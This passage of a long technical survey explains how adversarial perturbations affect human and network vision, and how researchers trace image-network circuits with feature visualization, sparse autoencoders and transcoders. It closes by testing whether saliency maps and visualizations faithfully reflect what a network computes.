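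Agreement also depended on the particular image. The method that produced the fooling images had made five for each class. When Dujmović and colleagues tested people on these images, agreement was well above chance for the image that people found most like the class and below chance for the one they found least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

Zhou and Firestone anticipated part of this criticism. They doubt that their participants truly recognized most of the images, and they point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is a dog. A network that must always choose one of its labels cannot express this difference, so it may answer "bagel" only because that is the closest match. This is a fair point about the label, but it doesn't explain why the network is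 so confident or why people so often find a different label closer.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to the ten class labels in its test, so researchers can separate people who recognize something from people who make a lucky guess.

### Being influenced without recognizing anything

Zhou and Firestone used images with visible patterns. The non-robust features described in the previous section matter most when a photograph still looks ordinary, such as the panda that a network calls a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in that picture, even in a forced choice.

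In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder so that even a weak effect would change people's answers. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, then a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and blurred each network's input roughly as the eye does so that the perturbation couldn't depend on detail people would miss. Each perturbation changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, enough for people to notice.

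A perturbation might cause people to make errors just by lowering the picture's quality. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also tested pictures to which they had added the same perturbation upside down, which had almost no effect on networks. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on those with the upside-down perturbation.

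Another condition gives better evidence that people responded to the content of the perturbation. Participants might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Both answers are wrong, so poor picture quality would not explain a preference for "dog". In all three pairs of classes, participants chose the class that the perturbation was meant to suggest more than half the time.

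People who could look for as long as they liked generally weren't fooled. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether the alterations still have a weaker influence when there is no time limit. They showed participants two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with colour values changed by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. In the most informative experiment, which had 389 participants, one version of an omelette photograph, for example, might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the more cat-like version in some blocks and the more truck-like version in others.

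People's choices changed with the question they heard and favoured the version that networks would choose. This rules out several simple explanations, such as a preference for the sharper or less distorted picture, which would have led people to choose the same version whichever question they heard. On average, they chose the networks' version between 5 and 7 percentage points more often than they would have by guessing. Two related experiments, with 389 and 396 participants, also found small effects in the same direction.

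Even a change of 2 steps had a measurable effect. Participants chose the version that matched the perturbation 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the perturbation. If the perturbation determined the answer in some trials and participants guessed in the rest, 52 percent means that it determined the answer in only 4 percent of trials, because half of the guesses in the other 96 percent would match by chance. The same calculation gives about 71 percent for the network.

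So a pattern can influence people who don't recognize it. Participants in this experiment didn't have to see a cat in the omelette, and those in a separate test made few errors when naming the object in a picture, even with changes of 16 steps. Hundreds of answers can reveal a small bias that no participant could report. The experiment shows that human vision is sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but not that people could identify those patterns from their own perception.

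Some of the patterns may be ordinary features such as edges. In a further experiment, 396 participants compared perturbations from a convolutional network with ones from a network built on self-attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from distant parts of an image. Participants tended to choose the self-attention versions as more like the target class. Those perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the strength of the edges. Veerabadran and colleagues infer that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images.

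### Does amplification help?

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people may miss tiny perturbations because of the limits of their eyesight, not because of the concepts they use to classify objects. If so, people could study the patterns with magnification, as they study bacteria through a microscope. To magnify a perturbation, a researcher can simply subtract the original picture from the altered one and multiply the differences, for example by 50.

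Amplifying a perturbation makes it visible, but not necessarily meaningful. If the perturbation raises every pixel by one step, the amplified version is an even grey, and anyone can see that the change brightened the image. If it raises half of the pixels and lowers the other half in an order that looks random, the amplified version is static. People can see every dot, but they know no more about why the network responds to the pattern.

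The panda's perturbation seems to be of this kind. Its changes are smaller than one brightness step, too small to store in an ordinary image file. Elsayed and colleagues report that people can't recognize any meaningful structure in them, even after magnification.

Dujmović and colleagues tested other patterns that people could see clearly. They generated static-like images that either AlexNet, an older convolutional network, or ResNet-18 confidently assigned to an ImageNet class. Participants saw three of these images at a time, along with ordinary photographs of one class, and chose the image that matched the photographs. They agreed with the networks at the chance rate of one in three, and no single image did significantly better.

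They also object more generally to attributing the difference to eyesight. The same method produces some images that people can match to the network's label and some that they can't, and we have no reason to think the network relies on invisible detail only in the second case. Other attacks fool networks by visibly changing an object's colour or pose. In such cases, they write, networks rely on features "that humans can see but ignore".

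*Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images* used brain imaging to compare three people's responses to pictures in five brain regions. Pictures that fooled AlexNet but looked normal to people produced responses similar to those for ordinary pictures. For images that looked meaningless to people but that AlexNet classified as objects, the similarity to responses for ordinary pictures was significant in only four of 15 tests.

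People could learn with practice to recognise patterns that at first seem meaningless. In Zhou and Firestone's experiment with static, participants did better on later trials than on earlier ones. But they chose from the same eight images in every trial, so they may have improved partly by ruling out the ones they had already matched.

### Averaging the noise away

Amplifying a perturbation strengthens everything in it equally, including any noise that obscures a recognizable shape. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the noise first.

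1. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, such as tree frog, teapot and pizza.
2. For each photograph, they computed perturbations with 270 different networks. They did this ten times per network, adding slightly different random noise to the photograph each time, which gave 2,700 perturbations.
3. They averaged the 2,700 perturbations and adjusted the contrast so that people could see the result.
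4. They showed people only this averaged perturbation, without the photograph, and asked which of the 20 classes it belonged to.

Averaging works because noise that differs from one perturbation to the next tends to cancel, while a shared shape remains. If the noise in all 2,700 perturbations were independent, averaging would reduce it by a factor of about 52, the square root of 2,700. A shape that began one-tenth as strong as the noise would end up about five times as strong as the noise. The real gain is probably smaller, because the ten perturbations from one network are likely to share some noise.

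Menn and colleagues divided 200 perturbations into four equal sets and had twelve people judge each set, for a total of 48 participants. After they discarded the best and worst score in each group, the average accuracy was 80.7 percent, compared with a chance level of 5 percent. They didn't test people on perturbations from a single network. Instead, they tested another network, VGG-16, on both kinds. It named the right class for 5.5 percent of perturbations from ResNet-50 alone and 56 percent of the averaged ones.

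The averaged perturbations also fooled networks more often. Four test networks, which were not among the 270, classified 81.8 percent of the original pictures correctly. Perturbations from ResNet-50 alone, with every value changed by about 5 steps out of 255, reduced this to 63.3 percent, and averaged perturbations of the same strength reduced it to 13.2 percent. Accuracy was between 32 and 37 percent when Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation that lay on the object, and between 61 and 69 percent when they kept only the part on the background. The recognizable shape therefore seems to cause much of the drop in accuracy.

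In the perturbations, people recognised the object from the original photograph. The perturbation for a photograph of a tree frog looked like a faint negative of the frog, and adding it reduced the contrast of the features that identify a frog. One network then classified the picture as an African chameleon, though nobody had found a chameleon in the perturbation. These attacks only had to make the networks give some wrong answer, so weakening the evidence for the right one was enough.

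The experiments in the previous section mostly used perturbations aimed at a chosen class, such as "deer". Averaging across networks reveals less for perturbations of this kind. When Menn and colleagues perturbed a picture of a hen towards "cock", the crest became larger and redder, and when they perturbed a Siamese cat towards "tiger", it acquired orange fur and clearer stripes. Between very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes differed from network to network and tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues do not report testing people on these pictures.

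Averaging also removes whatever the networks don't share, and an individual network may rely on some of it. In the same way, an average of 270 people's handwriting would show the common shape of a letter but none of the quirks that identify a writer. The averaged pattern may therefore not be enough to explain why a particular ResNet-50 changed its answer.

Two other papers disagree about whether perturbations that fool many networks are easier for people to see. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that perturbations look more meaningful when researchers compute them with more networks, but this is based on the researchers' own inspection of the images. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared human judgements of altered pictures with how well the alterations fooled other networks, and found the two largely unrelated. But it measured how noticeable the alterations were, and people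 can notice a change without recognizing what it depicts.

### Fragile parts of familiar things

A dog's nose has a fine texture that might help a network identify dogs. A small perturbation could disrupt the texture without visibly changing the dog's shape, so the texture would be a non-robust feature. An isolated scrap of the texture might look like noise to a person, but it would still be part of a nose, and a nose is an ordinary reason to classify an image as a dog.

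In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that many non-robust features are of this kind. They describe these features as entangled with robust ones, and contrast them with features that respond to unrelated artefacts in an image dataset, such as the sensor noise of one phone model.

To test this, they repeated the fixed-label training of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only fragile features point to the right class. They then tested the network on pictures they had generated to keep only the features a robust network uses. If the fragile features came from unrelated artefacts, the test pictures would lack them, and the network should score below chance because the visible features had misled it in training. If the fragile features were parts of noses and whiskers, some would remain in the test pictures.

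The network scored above chance on both sets of pictures. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 percent, it scored between 11.1 and 14.3 percent, depending on which robust network Springer and colleagues used to make the test pictures. On small ImageNet pictures in nine classes, where chance is 11.1 percent, it scored between 21.8 and 24.4 percent. The researchers regard these figures as a lower limit, because any visible features the network had learned would reduce its score.

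The effect on CIFAR-10 is small, and the test depends on the pictures containing only robust features. Crawford and colleagues later concluded that pictures filtered in much the same way still contained non-robust features, so the network may have responded to those. Springer and colleagues claim only that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones. If they are right, a researcher could explain part of a noise-like perturbation by finding the familiar object it belongs to, even though people would not recognize that part on its own.

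### Patterns from robust networks

Training also affects whether people can recognize a network's patterns. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary versions of ResNet-50 with adversarially trained ones. The researchers used each network to perturb animal photographs, then showed the results to online participants for a fifth of a second. Participants chose among nine classes, such as dog, frog and crab, so chance was about 11 percent.

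Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With perturbations of the same size from a robust network, about 90 percent of answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60 percent of the time. Blending in part of a real picture of that class, while changing the original by the same total amount, had no such effect. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference to how much the perturbations disrupted people's answers.

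These perturbations were not tiny, as the largest were equivalent to changing every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. People needed perturbations roughly twice as strong as the robust networks did. The small biases that Veerabadran and colleagues measured don't contradict the result for the ordinary network, because those researchers combined several networks and asked people to compare two nearly identical pictures. In a choice among nine animals, by contrast, the original animal easily dominates a faint pattern.

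The ordinary and robust networks had the same design, so the design alone doesn't determine whether their patterns make sense to people. Adversarial training makes many of the patterns recognizable, but it produces a different network, so it doesn't explain what the patterns in the ordinary ResNet-50 mean.

McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, found a similar contrast in models of the brain. They used features from image networks to predict how brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes would react to photographs. The models predicted recorded brain responses about equally well, but tiny perturbations to the photographs could drastically change the predictions of models built on ordinary networks. A perturbation made for one of these models often had little effect on the others. Perturbations made using robust networks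 transferred better between models and changed the pictures in ways that made sense to people. McNeal and Ratan Murty suggest that these changes follow patterns that human vision is tuned to, and propose testing this by showing the altered pictures to people and animals while recording their brain responses.

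## How far have image networks been traced from pixels to decision?

People who judge altered pictures see only a network's inputs and outputs. Starting in 2018, a group at OpenAI tried to recover a network's method from its weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports thousands of hours spent studying individual units. Its examples come from InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014 with roughly 7 million weights. InceptionV1 has about 5,800 units, each of which is a filter that produces an activation at every position in the image.

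Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* divides the job into two difficult steps. Researchers have to understand the units correctly, and then the weights that connect them. A weight of 0.3 means something to a person only if they know what the units represent, for example that the weight runs from "wheel" to "car".

### Guessing what a unit detects

Feature visualization is a method for computing a picture that strongly activates a given unit. Researchers start from noise and adjust the pixels as in an adversarial attack, but they raise the unit's activation instead of the score of a wrong label. They restrict the search to avoid meaningless fine texture, for example by shifting and rotating the picture slightly at every step so that only patterns that survive these movements build up.

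For a unit known as 3b:379, the resulting picture shows a curve with contrasting colours on its two sides and short lines at right angles to it. The procedure added only what raised the unit's activation, so the curve causes the activation and doesn't merely accompany it. However, the procedure's restrictions favour patterns that people can see, so a faint, noise-like pattern might also activate the unit.

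Researchers can also look for ordinary photographs that activate the unit, called dataset examples. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. It helps to include photographs that activate the unit more weakly, which in this case show flatter curves, curves at slightly wrong angles and, when activation is near zero, straight lines.

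### Ten curve detectors

Unit 3b:379 belongs to a family of ten units in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether "curve detector" is an accurate name for these units.

Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and pictures without a curve. He did not see the unit's activations while sorting, yet the groups matched different ranges of activation well. But strong activations are very rare, and the unit is inactive or barely active in most cases. When the researchers weighted the pictures by their contribution to the unit's total activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of it.

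The other 45 percent could mean that the unit also detects something other than curves. To check, the researchers traced activations back to the parts of the picture that had caused them, and found that many pictures without an obvious curve contained a subtle one. Cammarata had missed some of these partly because he began to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves. The researchers call the 55 percent a conservative figure, although they made both the original labels and the later corrections themselves.

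Drawn curves gave a more controlled test because the researchers could choose the radius, angle and colour. Some drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. When the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's activation fell as the next one's rose. Colour and brightness made little difference. But some barely visible differences in angle or curvature changed the activation by several standard deviations, so even a feature with a familiar name can be fragile.

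### How edges become curves

Suppose a layer already has units that detect short lines at three angles. A unit in the next layer can detect an arch by combining them at three neighbouring positions, with these made-up weights:

```
               left    middle    right
rising  /       +1        0        −1
flat    —        0       +1         0
falling \       −1        0        +1
```

The unit adds up the weighted activations, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. An arch has a rising line on the left, a flat one in the middle and a falling one on the right, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A straight horizontal line gives 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. An upside-down arch gives −1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = −2, so the unit outputs 0.

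A person can read this method from the table, because the positive weights lie where the pieces of an arch would be. They can also predict that swapping the top and bottom rows will make the unit detect upside-down arches.

InceptionV1 does something similar over several layers. Edge filters feed into detectors for lines and small curves, which feed into the ten curve detectors. Each small-curve detector connects to each of the ten through 25 weights, one for each position in a 5 by 5 grid. When both detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve in the grid. A small piece of curve therefore raises the later detector's activation if it lies along the larger curve. Small-curve detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights in the same places.

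The ten curve detectors respond most strongly to curves at different orientations, and their patterns of weights are rotated to match. A person who understands one detector can therefore get the other nine by rotating it, which makes the account much shorter. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit. They admit that the circuit for the curve detectors also has many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

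In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their explanation by using it to set the weights of a small network by hand. They then compared the handmade units with the original ones in InceptionV1, using drawn curves with many radii and orientations. The activations were approximately the same, but the handmade network coped less well with changes in colour and texture, so the explanation left out part of what the trained weights do.

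The handmade curve detectors pass a small version of Lillicrap and Kording's test, since the researchers wrote the weights themselves instead of training them. They also had to predict what a whole set of new weights would do.

### What this took, and how much it covered

The curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, less than 1 percent of those in InceptionV1. The researchers expected to understand its ten units in a week but spent months on them, and they write that a complete investigation would fill a book. If every ten units took three months, all 5,800 units in the network would take 145 years.

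That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The researchers spent much of the time inventing reusable methods, and they say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance. They also sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers, about 18 percent of InceptionV1's units, into families such as lines, textures and small circles. However, they spent only a few minutes on some units, and some families are little more than convenient labels.

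Findings about one network may also save researchers work on the next. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in InceptionV1 and also in AlexNet, VGG19 and a relative of ResNet-50. They call this evidence anecdotal, because they had not compared the circuits carefully and had seen only a few simple features recur.

### Features that nobody had expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes a feature that nobody had predicted. Fifteen units in InceptionV1 respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. The feature has an obvious use, because when a photograph has a blurred background, the change from fine detail to smoothness often marks the edge of an object. This finding matters because people already knew about curves, so the success with curve detectors alone might mean only that researchers can find what they expect to find.

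These units at first confused Olah and colleagues, who were unfamiliar with the concept. One sentence was enough to explain it, so it was not incomprehensible to humans.

Deeper in the network, Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each reduces the other's activity. A later unit responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training hadn't produced something cruder, such as a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts. This circuit, at least, is more orderly than a collection of unrelated heuristics.

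They also found a car detector, built from three features in the layer before it. Windows near the top of the patch raise its activation, as do wheels near the bottom. A car body also raises it, especially in the lower part. A person can predict from these weights that a car with its wheels on the roof would activate the detector less than a normal car would.

In the next layer, however, the researchers found no unit dedicated to cars. The network had spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs.

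### Three features in two units

Many units respond to unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, so the unit doesn't seem to detect a subtle property they share.

Such units make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings, and nobody can tell from the number which of them matter.

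Olah and colleagues explain these units by superposition. Suppose a layer has only two units but has to record whether a picture contains a car, a dog or a cup. A car activates unit 1, a dog activates unit 2, and a cup activates both. The next layer can recover the three features with simple sums, replacing negative results with 0:

- car = unit 1 − unit 2
- dog = unit 2 − unit 1
- cup = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1

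| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Car | Dog | Cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method works as long as only one of the objects appears at a time. If a car and a dog appear together, the network wrongly detects a cup. When such pictures are rare, an extra feature may be worth an occasional mistake.

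The layer contains three ordinary features, each corresponding to a particular combination of the two units' activations, which researchers call a direction. Someone who studies unit 1 alone will find that it responds to both cars and cups, and may conclude that it is incomprehensible. A layer can hold only as many completely independent directions as it has units, but the number of almost independent directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so larger layers have room for far more features.

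### Pulling the features apart

If superposition is the problem, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what they mean, and they use sparse autoencoders to do this. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one to extract interpretable features from a small language model. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the network where the work on circuits had begun.

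1. Gorton ran InceptionV1 on its training pictures and recorded the activations of one layer at ten positions in each picture.
2. The autoencoder turned each list of activations into a longer list of feature activations, two to eight times as long, depending on the layer.
3. It then tried to rebuild the original list. Each feature has a direction, and the autoencoder multiplied each direction by the activation of its feature and added up the results.
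4. Training adjusted the autoencoder's weights to make the rebuilt list accurate, but with a penalty on the total activation of the features. The penalty encourages the autoencoder to use as few features as possible.
5. Gorton worked out what the resulting features detect with feature visualization and dataset examples, just as earlier researchers had done for units.

In the example with two units, the autoencoder could learn the directions (1, 0) for cars, (0, 1) for dogs and (1, 1) for cups. It could then rebuild the activations 1 and 1 from a car and a dog or from a single cup. The penalty favors the cup. This is right except in the rare picture that contains a car and a dog, so the method depends on features being rare enough that they seldom occur together.

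The ten curve detectors covered some orientations poorly. Gorton found curve features that filled several of these gaps. People who studied one unit at a time could not see these features, because the network had spread them over several units. Another unit, which nobody had managed to classify, turned out to combine features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complicated edges.

Unit 3b:359 responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features, but also kept a feature that responded to both. Gorton suspected that this double feature was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double feature became weaker and the single ones stronger. This supports the suspicion, but also means that the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

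Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and supports its claims with examples rather than a systematic survey. An autoencoder eight times as wide as a layer also gives people eight times as many things to name. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) concludes that researchers still have work to do to understand InceptionV1 as a whole, and suggests automating the naming.

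### From convolutional networks to transformers

Transformers are harder to trace than convolutional networks. They divide an image into patches, often hundreds, and attention lets each patch use information from every other patch. A diagram of all these connections would be far too large to read.

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, which the next layer takes as its input. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained sparse autoencoders on this total after each layer and traced how features in one layer affect features in the next. They simplified the problem by not modelling attention itself and by averaging each feature over all the patches.

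They did this for three transformers and labelled 6,600 features by hand, 200 for each layer they studied. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated the features as easier to interpret than single units. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, and took considerable effort to recognize.

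One of their examples follows a photograph of a Granny Smith apple through the network, showing only the three most important features in each layer. Up to layer 5, these features mostly respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that is active only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it remains the main influence on the final answer. The researchers also found a circuit in which colour contrasts form lines and lines form curves, much as in InceptionV1.

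To test such circuits, they kept the chosen features, set the others to typical values, and measured how much of the score for the correct class remained. They tried circuits of different sizes on 1,500 ImageNet pictures and averaged the results.

| Circuit made of | Transformer trained with labels | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen features | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Chosen units | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
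| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |

DINOv2 learned from pictures without labels, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Each picture has its own circuit, the 94.1 percent score covers only one class, and the average doesn't show how well three features per layer would do, so the score doesn't mean that people understand 94 percent of the first network. In another test, the researchers switched off a circuit's features in one layer, and the activations of its later features fell by only 54 or 55 percent, so much of what drove those later features lay outside the circuit.

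A circuit is more convincing if it leads to a successful prediction. In ImageNet, many photographs of freight cars also show graffiti. The researchers found a graffiti feature in the circuit for one such photograph and predicted that the network used graffiti as a sign of a freight car. They looked for similar misleading features in six other classes and switched off the ones they found. The network became better at telling pictures of the real object from pictures that contain only the misleading feature, improving from 0.854 to 0.904 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

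Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explain how attention and the other operations inside each layer work. They can say that "green" and "round" contribute to "Granny Smith", but not exactly how the network combines them.

### Tracing abstract ideas

The examples traced so far are things that can be photographed, such as apples and curves. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how CLIP recognizes icons for abstract ideas. An icon for "angry", for example, may show a face and a fire.

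The researchers used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of part of a layer from its input, using a limited number of features. They then traced the features that raised the score for the abstract word. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as faces and fire gained influence in later layers. When an icon contained the word itself, CLIP often relied on features for text instead.

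Ding and colleagues added random disturbances to the strongest paths. When the affected features carried half of the total influence, strong disturbances cut the probability of the correct word to about a seventh. Disturbing randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But the circuit alone did not restore the original score, and the researchers had to add back 3 to 4 percent of the active features outside it.

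The transcoders used by Ding and colleagues allow 1,024 active features at once, far more than anyone could consider together, so the readable paths are a small selection. A language model named the concepts and classified them as colours, objects, text or abstract ideas. When at least two of three human judges agreed on a category, the model's choice matched theirs 85 percent of the time. Ding and colleagues describe their circuits as useful approximations, not complete accounts. They tested simple icons rather than cluttered photographs.

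### Are features the right pieces?

All these methods assume that each feature corresponds to a direction, so that a picture can have more or less of it. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) studies DINOv2 under this assumption but ends up questioning it. DINOv2 used different features for different tasks: three families of visual cues for judging depth, boundary features for separating objects from their surroundings, and, for classification, "Elsewhere" detectors, which are active everywhere in the picture except on the object.

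An Elsewhere detector for rabbits is strange, but it can be described well enough as responding everywhere in the image except on the rabbit. A researcher who looked only at the patches where it responds most strongly would see grass and sky, and might wrongly conclude that it detects scenery.

The study also found patterns that don't fit the idea of separate directions. It proposes that the activations for a patch are a mixture of landmarks, such as "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around a landmark, as "brown" covers a range of shades. If this is correct, a sparse autoencoder might split one region into many directions and make a simple concept look like many unrelated ones. People would still understand "brown" and "fluffy", but researchers would need a different method to find them.

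### Networks built to be read

Engineers can also try to build a network whose weights are easier to read. Rectified linear units are an obstacle, because different ones output 0 for different pictures. A bilinear layer does without them. It computes two weighted sums and multiplies them. For two pixels *p* and *q*, a unit might compute:

(*p* + 2*q*) × (3*p* + *q*) = 3*p*² + 7*pq* + 2*q*²

The numbers 3, 7 and 2 are the same for every picture, so they describe the unit completely. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, each class score would have 307,720 such numbers. That is too many to read, but a standard method from linear algebra can rewrite the score as a sum of squared patterns. For example, 4*pq* equals (*p* + *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)², so the score rises when the two pixels are bright together and falls when they differ. Each pattern has one weight per pixel, so researchers can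 display it as a picture.

In 2024, Pearce and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify digits and small pictures of clothing. They found that a few patterns accounted for most of the computation, and they could design adversarial perturbations from the weights alone. They describe bilinear layers as performing competitively with ordinary ones. But classifying digits is much easier than classifying photographs, and adding layers quickly makes the method impractical. A second bilinear layer multiplies the products of the first, so its output depends on groups of four pixels, and an image of a digit contains about 16 billion such groups.

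Another approach is to train a network with few connections. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models and forced most of their weights to be 0. For simple tasks, they could cut these models down to small circuits whose parts often matched human concepts. Removing more connections made the models easier to read but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

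ResNet-50 is about that size, so size alone doesn't rule out a readable image network. But a network with few connections might need more weights to be as accurate, and the visual details needed to recognize a thousand kinds of object might not separate as neatly as the rules of a simple language task. A readable network that matched ResNet-50's accuracy would show that the task itself doesn't make understanding impossible, but it wouldn't explain how ResNet-50 makes its decisions.

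## Do the explanations hold up when they are tested?

The two-weight network from the discussion of training turns an input of 1 into an output of 6, with weights near 1.80 and 3.34. Suppose somebody says that it doubles its input and then triples the result. This explanation is easy to grasp and predicts every output almost perfectly, but the network neither doubles nor triples anything. A researcher can expose the error by setting the number between the two steps to 2 by hand. If the explanation were right, the output would be 2 × 3 = 6, but the network gives 2 × 3.34 = 6.68.

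Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, rather than how plausible it sounds. This explanation matches the network's outputs but not its internal steps. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know which label comes out, but not for understanding the network, which includes predicting what happens when somebody changes it.

Experts can make this kind of mistake too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that reverse-engineered the same model and proposed contradictory mechanisms, both of which had seemed valid. At most one can be right about the internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that an explanation refer to things that exist in the network, trace a chain of causes through them, and make predictions that could fail. They give particular weight to whether an explanation succeeds on observations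 the researchers didn't have when they devised it.

### Heatmaps that survive a scrambled network

A popular way to explain a single decision is a heatmap, which colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient, calculated for pixels instead of weights, to measure how much the "bird" score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation works back through the layers in a similar way but discards negative values at each rectified linear unit. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map.

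A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, a relative of InceptionV1, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output. The gradient and GradCAM heatmaps changed, but those from guided backpropagation, and from a combination of it with GradCAM, still outlined the bird in the photograph after all the learned weights had been replaced.

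In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so a network could only memorize them. The network reached more than 95 percent accuracy on those pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. On a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer.

Some methods multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness, and a row of five pixels shows how this can mislead. The background is 0 and the stroke of the digit is 1:

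```
pixels               0      0      1      1      0
random gradients     0.3   −0.8    0.5   −0.2    0.9
products             0      0      0.5   −0.2    0
```

The products are nonzero only on the stroke, whatever the gradients are. Someone who looks only at their size, not their sign, will see a neat digit and may think the network has found it. Adebayo and colleagues saw this effect in real networks. The bird remained visible in such heatmaps after they randomized several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values was now unrelated to the original. Some heatmaps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

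*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that these results depend on the task. If a photograph contains one bird against a plain background, good and bad methods may both highlight the bird. The paper's tests used pictures that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its heatmaps for trained and random networks looked different. The method can therefore carry information about a network, but a highlighted bird in an ordinary photograph is poor evidence that it has done so. Passing such a test also shows only a limited amount, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still give a wrong account of the decision.

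Even a faithful heatmap gives only a location, and doesn't reveal which pattern at that location the network used.

### Visualizations that show the wrong thing

Feature visualization is meant to show what a unit detects. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a doughnut.

The researchers built a new unit from two existing units of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for doughnuts, and a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. When the classifier outputs 1, a large negative number suppresses the doughnut signal, so the new unit copies the feather unit. When it outputs 0, the feather signal is suppressed and the new unit copies the doughnut unit. Feature visualization starts from noise and never produces anything like a photograph, so it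 only shows what activates the doughnut unit. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

They also changed the visualizations without using a classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added weights that have no effect until the activation exceeds the highest level reached on photographs. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualization, while the network's accuracy did not change.

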